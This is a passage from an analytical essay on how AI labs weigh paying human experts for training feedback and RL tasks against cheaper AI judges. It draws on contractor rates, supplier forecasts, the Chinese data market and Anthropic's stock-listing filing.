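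PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, also reports that recruiters advertise up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for attorneys. Lawyers charge more for everything, so their higher rate is weak evidence that AI feedback is closer to experts in coding than in law. It is more useful to compare the rate with lawyers' usual pay. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at about $200 an hour. A top advertised rate of twice that suggests that good lawyers are hard to recruit for this work, and perhaps that the labs value it highly.

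The type of product has also changed. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and all four now sell RL environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and rarely $20,000. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A $300,000 replica that supports 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each task.

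A lab that wanted AI to take over the judging would buy reusable tasks and graders. Spending may also peak one field at a time. Mathematics and coding came first, and spending on office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets is now growing quickly. One interviewee thought spending on mathematics might be shrinking. Verifiers work best in mathematics, so it should be the first field to need fewer experts. However, a founder explained the decline differently, saying that training on mathematics improves other skills less.

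Labs have to replace tasks, like labels, as models improve. An interviewee said a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The lab then has to buy harder tasks, even if its judge applies every rubric perfectly. Spending could therefore stay high after AI feedback matches expert feedback, until experts can no longer find tasks the model fails.

It is too early to say whether Mechanize's price prediction came true, because the $200 to $2,000 range dates from early 2026, several months before the deadline. The top of the range is close to "a few thousand dollars", but the bottom is far below it. Mechanize also predicted a move from low-paid contractors to full-time experts, and there is some sign of that, as Huxiu reports that Handshake employs about 800 experts full-time.

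Labs are also bringing more of the work in-house. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this lets labs avoid suppliers' margins, keep their training priorities secret and use their own expertise in AI research. A permanent team makes most sense if the need for it will last, but the team could equally be building the system that replaces the experts.

Prices for exclusive tasks are even harder to interpret. Two founders said that labs pay four to five times as much when no competitor may buy the same task. A supplier with four or five customers would have to charge about that much to make up for the lost sales, so the higher price may not show how valuable the labs think expert work is.

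Chinese model makers have become stricter about the data they buy. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they now calculate the return on their purchases using ablation, which means training a model with and without a supplier's data and comparing the results. They also blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. A record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a complex task about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). A lab that pays these prices after an ablation has direct evidence that the data helps its current model, but the ablation can't show whether the next model will need it.

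The size of the Chinese market is uncertain. Huxiu estimates China's budget for core advanced data at between one and two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. That is less than the $500 million that the six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend with American firms alone. Both figures can be right only if the first excludes foreign suppliers or uses a narrower definition of data.

The overall mix fits the second and third predictions in the table better than the first. Telling the second from the third would require checking whether spending fell in several fields after AI feedback had clearly caught up there. Mathematics is the only candidate for such a field so far.

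### Contractors who hand in AI feedback

Some of the money spent on human feedback buys AI feedback by accident. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September 2026 investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that three contractors on OpenAI projects said AI use was against the rules. Two said that people had lost their work for it, and one called it a frequent reason for dismissal. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to ordinary users, so labs are still buying that kind of feedback too.

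Even the reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use translation software or Grammarly, a writing aid. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

OpenAI can produce AI feedback itself for almost nothing, so the ban is good evidence that it wants something its models don't provide. That could be independent opinions rather than better judgment. Even people who are no more accurate than a lab's AI judge can be useful to it, because they make different mistakes.

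Reviewers look for AI use by watching for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work that arrives too quickly. Their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable. These checks suggest that AI-written ratings, at least in these projects, are not obviously worse than human ones, because otherwise reviewers could simply reject bad work.

Nobody knows how much supposedly human data comes from models. One researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain cited such data as a problem in managing contractors. Huxiu describes a more organised practice in China, where suppliers use experts' names to endorse synthetic data. It also describes a five-million-yuan order that was subcontracted repeatedly until the price per item fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan, less than 50 US cents. In that order, the first 5% of the data was careful work and the rest was padding.

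Experts' secret use of AI models affects the agreement gap as well as the spending figures. Two experts who consult the same model will agree with each other more often than independent experts would, and both will agree more with a judge built on that model. A study that used their labels could therefore show crossover when the judge was mostly agreeing with answers from its own underlying model.

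### Why pay $400 an hour when a verdict costs almost nothing?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, whereas lawyers' hourly rates have not fallen.

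Experts already cost far more than AI for routine judging. A lawyer who charged $400 an hour and applied one criterion a minute would cost $6.67 per verdict, more than 50,000 times as much as the AI judge in *Autorubric*. Legal verdicts would need a better AI judge than that one, but even at 100 times the price, AI would be much cheaper than the lawyer wherever it was good enough. The firmest conclusion these prices support is that labs that still pay experts must believe that their models can't do part of the work, or that an independent opinion is worth the money.

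However, spending on experts can rise while their role shrinks. Suppose a lab goes from 100,000 expert verdicts and a million AI verdicts a year to 200,000 expert verdicts and a billion AI ones. Its spending on experts doubles, while their share of all verdicts falls from 9% to 0.02%. Cheaper AI feedback can even cause the increase in spending, because it lets a lab train on more tasks, and the lab then needs more experts to write and check them.

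Expert work is also cheap enough for a lab to buy as insurance. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of research computing and could buy $1 billion of expert work, roughly OpenAI's position in 2025. It thinks there is a 75% chance that AI-made tasks would work just as well, but if they didn't, half the computing would be wasted. Going without experts would cost an expected 0.25 × $5 billion, or $1.25 billion. That is more than the $1 billion price of the experts, so the lab should hire them even though it thinks they are probably unnecessary.

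Most purchases also don't commit a lab for long. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars per quarter. A lab that expected to stop needing experts in 2028 could sign the same contracts today as one that expected to need them until 2040.

### What each side has to gain

The people who sell expert work say demand for it will grow. Foody writes that as models become more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". He had just raised $750 million on that expectation, and Mechanize was recruiting engineers to build the expensive tasks it said labs would want.

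Foody's argument has merit, even though he has a stake in it. He distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company wants it done, under its own policies and systems. A model could match the best lawyers and still lack information about which clauses a certain bank always refuses, which someone would have to supply. Demand for this kind of private information could continue long after AI feedback matches expert feedback, so growth in this business wouldn't show that experts still judge better.

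Mercor's projections for investors give weaker support to the claim that labs will keep needing experts. According to 茄子, Mercor expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than makers of foundation models by 2028, and the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030. That could happen without the labs spending less. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 was running at $2 billion a year. If 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, they were paying about $1.8 billion. If Mercor's annual revenue grew beyond $5.5 billion, about three times that amount, its income from them could rise while their share fell below a third. Mercor also has a reason to forecast less dependence on them, because investors worry that a supplier with so few customers could lose one, as when Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach.

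Mercor also expects its gross margin to rise, from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two thirds to less than half. Mercor could achieve that without automation by selling the same tasks to several customers. Still, if it expected only the price of expertise to rise, it would not obviously forecast a higher margin. In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, which makes RL environments. Some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in certain settings.

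The opposing view is that AI will soon improve itself with little human help, but the labs that promote this view stand to gain from it. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A company selling shares benefits when investors expect its research to speed itself up, though securities law gives it reason not to overpromise. Neither Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways nor the key points in Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) include a figure for spending on human data.

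Automating AI research would not immediately make every expert unnecessary. A system that could run experiments on its own might still need a doctor to identify dangerous replies. Even in research, the best AI judge did much worse than people on Baig and colleagues' safety proposals. Anthropic's internal models may be better judges, but a plan to automate research is not evidence that they are.

The plan could temporarily raise spending on experts. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion of computing commitments over the next eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $7.8 billion. Much of that went to serving customers, but at this scale a flawed grader can waste far more money than a panel of specialists costs. Anthropic could therefore have good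 reason to hire more experts now, even if it expects to stop needing them within a few years.
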